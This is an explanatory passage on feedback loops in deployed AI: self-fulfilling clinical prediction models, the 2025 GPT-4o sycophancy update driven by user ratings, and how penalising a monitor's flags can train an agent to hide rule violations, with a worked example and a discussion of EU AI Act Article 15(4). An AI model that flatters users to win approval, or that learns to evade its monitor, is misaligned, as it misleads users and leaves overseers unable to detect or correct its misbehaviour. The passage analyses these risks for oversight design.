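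Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of low blood pressure without early treatment. Doctors act on its warnings and treat the patients early, which halves the risk, so only 20 develop low blood pressure. The model then appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and a developer who retrains it on these records gets a version that predicts 20%. If doctors then stop treating such patients early because the new version no longer warns them, the rate will return to 40 in every 100.

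Balcarcel and colleagues also give an example of the opposite loop. A hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the treatment, and they die. The next version of the model is trained on data that includes their deaths and predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it doesn't offer them the treatment.

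Both examples are hypothetical, but developers do have to retrain on records that an earlier model affected. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them, which complicated the update.

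In these cases, checking a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it helps or harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment and still harm patients. It also finds that a model becoming worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that deploying it has helped. An overseer who watches only accuracy might therefore withdraw a model that saves lives and keep one that leads to patients being denied treatment.

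The most direct test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns wards or hospitals to use the model or not and compares how patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. They also discuss models that predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment. Such a model can estimate a patient's risk as 40% without treatment and 20% with it, so a successful treatment no longer makes the prediction look wrong. However, this approach needs detailed data on who received which treatment. If the data don't come from a trial, it also relies on the strong assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

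### Learning to please the rater

Feedback can distort later decisions through the data on cases and outcomes. When developers train a system on people's reactions, the system can also learn to influence those reactions.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's stored instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

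The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Several small changes to a model's reward can together reverse what it learns, even if none would do so alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval the rest, the honest answer earns 0.92 and the flattering one 0.82. If the two count equally, the honest answer earns 0.80 and the flattering one 0.85. The flattering answer earns more whenever quality makes up less than 60% of the reward.

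Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

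The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if its answers haven't improved. The experts used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggested. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

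Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help when people sincerely prefer the worse answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues identified patterns where users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

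In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and may still miss harm that users never notice. In its later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The second promise probably matters more, because it lets OpenAI overrule the reward using evidence from outside it.

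If the lender trained its letter-writing model on applicants' ratings, the model might learn to soften refusals so much that applicants no longer understood them. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should therefore check a sample of letters against the files, and the lender should keep the results of this check out of the model's reward.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes a reward

A monitor can recognise misbehaviour by its signs, such as a suspicious command or reasoning about how to get round a rule. If developers penalise the system in training whenever the monitor flags misbehaviour, the system can improve its score by behaving better or by leaving fewer signs, and the reward is the same either way.

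Say the lender tests an agent 1,000 times, then trains it against its monitor and tests it again.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent breaks a rule | 100 | 20 |
| Violations that the monitor catches | 90 | 2 |
| Violations that the monitor misses | 10 | 18 |

Violations have fallen from 100 to 20, but the lender sees a fall from 90 to 2. The number that nobody notices has risen from 10 to 18. A developer could reasonably want 80 fewer violations, but the monitor now catches only 10% of them, down from 90%, and the lender can't learn this from the monitor's own reports. This tradeoff is worst where hidden violations do the most harm, or where the lender has no other way to find them.

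The same thing can happen without an agent. If the lender's alarm flags decisions made with low confidence, and developers reward the decision system for setting off fewer alarms, the system may learn to report high confidence in every decision. People respond to such pressure too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of how well overseers work are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors has reason to learn what those errors look like.

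OpenAI applies this principle to its models' chains of thought. Much of its training relies on graders, language models that read a record of what the trained model did and produce a score that feeds into the reward. OpenAI aims to hide the chain of thought from these graders so that the model has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good. Graders have sometimes seen it by accident, with no visible harm to monitoring, but OpenAI has kept the policy because it still expects that enough of this pressure would harm monitoring.

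Under this policy, when the chain of thought shows a model planning to cheat, developers can't just penalise the plan. They have to find out why cheating was rewarded and fix the task or the reward, which takes longer.

A monitor's verdicts can distort the choice of which version to release even if developers keep them out of the training reward. If developers train 20 versions and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they are selecting both for versions that behave well and for versions whose misbehavior the monitor misses. They need some data that they don't use for training or for choosing between versions.

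For example, the lender could reserve 100 of its 500 daily audits for monitoring and use the other 400 for training. The reserved audits would find about two errors on a normal day and four if the error rate doubled. Detecting a doubling would take roughly five times as many days as with all 500 audits, so the lender can either pay for more audits or accept slower warnings.

### Article 15(4) of the AI Act

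Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must build these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. According to Shojaei and colleagues, this duty falls on the provider, not the deployer.

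The article doesn't specify a remedy, so a provider could choose random audits, reweighting or something else. It is less clear which systems the article covers. A system that updates itself after each decision clearly continues to learn. But if the lender's developers retrain a fixed model every month, they could argue that the system itself doesn't learn, even though its refusals shape the next version's data in the same way. The sepsis model would raise a similar question, because its warnings change patients' records whether or not anyone retrains it.

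The word "biased" is also hard to apply to the interest-rate loop, because the loop ends with predictions that match outcomes exactly. A provider who checked only their accuracy would find nothing to correct.

If the lender buys its system from another company, that provider has the duty, but only the lender can grant loans at random, vary the interest rate or have auditors judge cases blind. The provider would need a contract in which the lender agrees to take these measures and give it access to the results.
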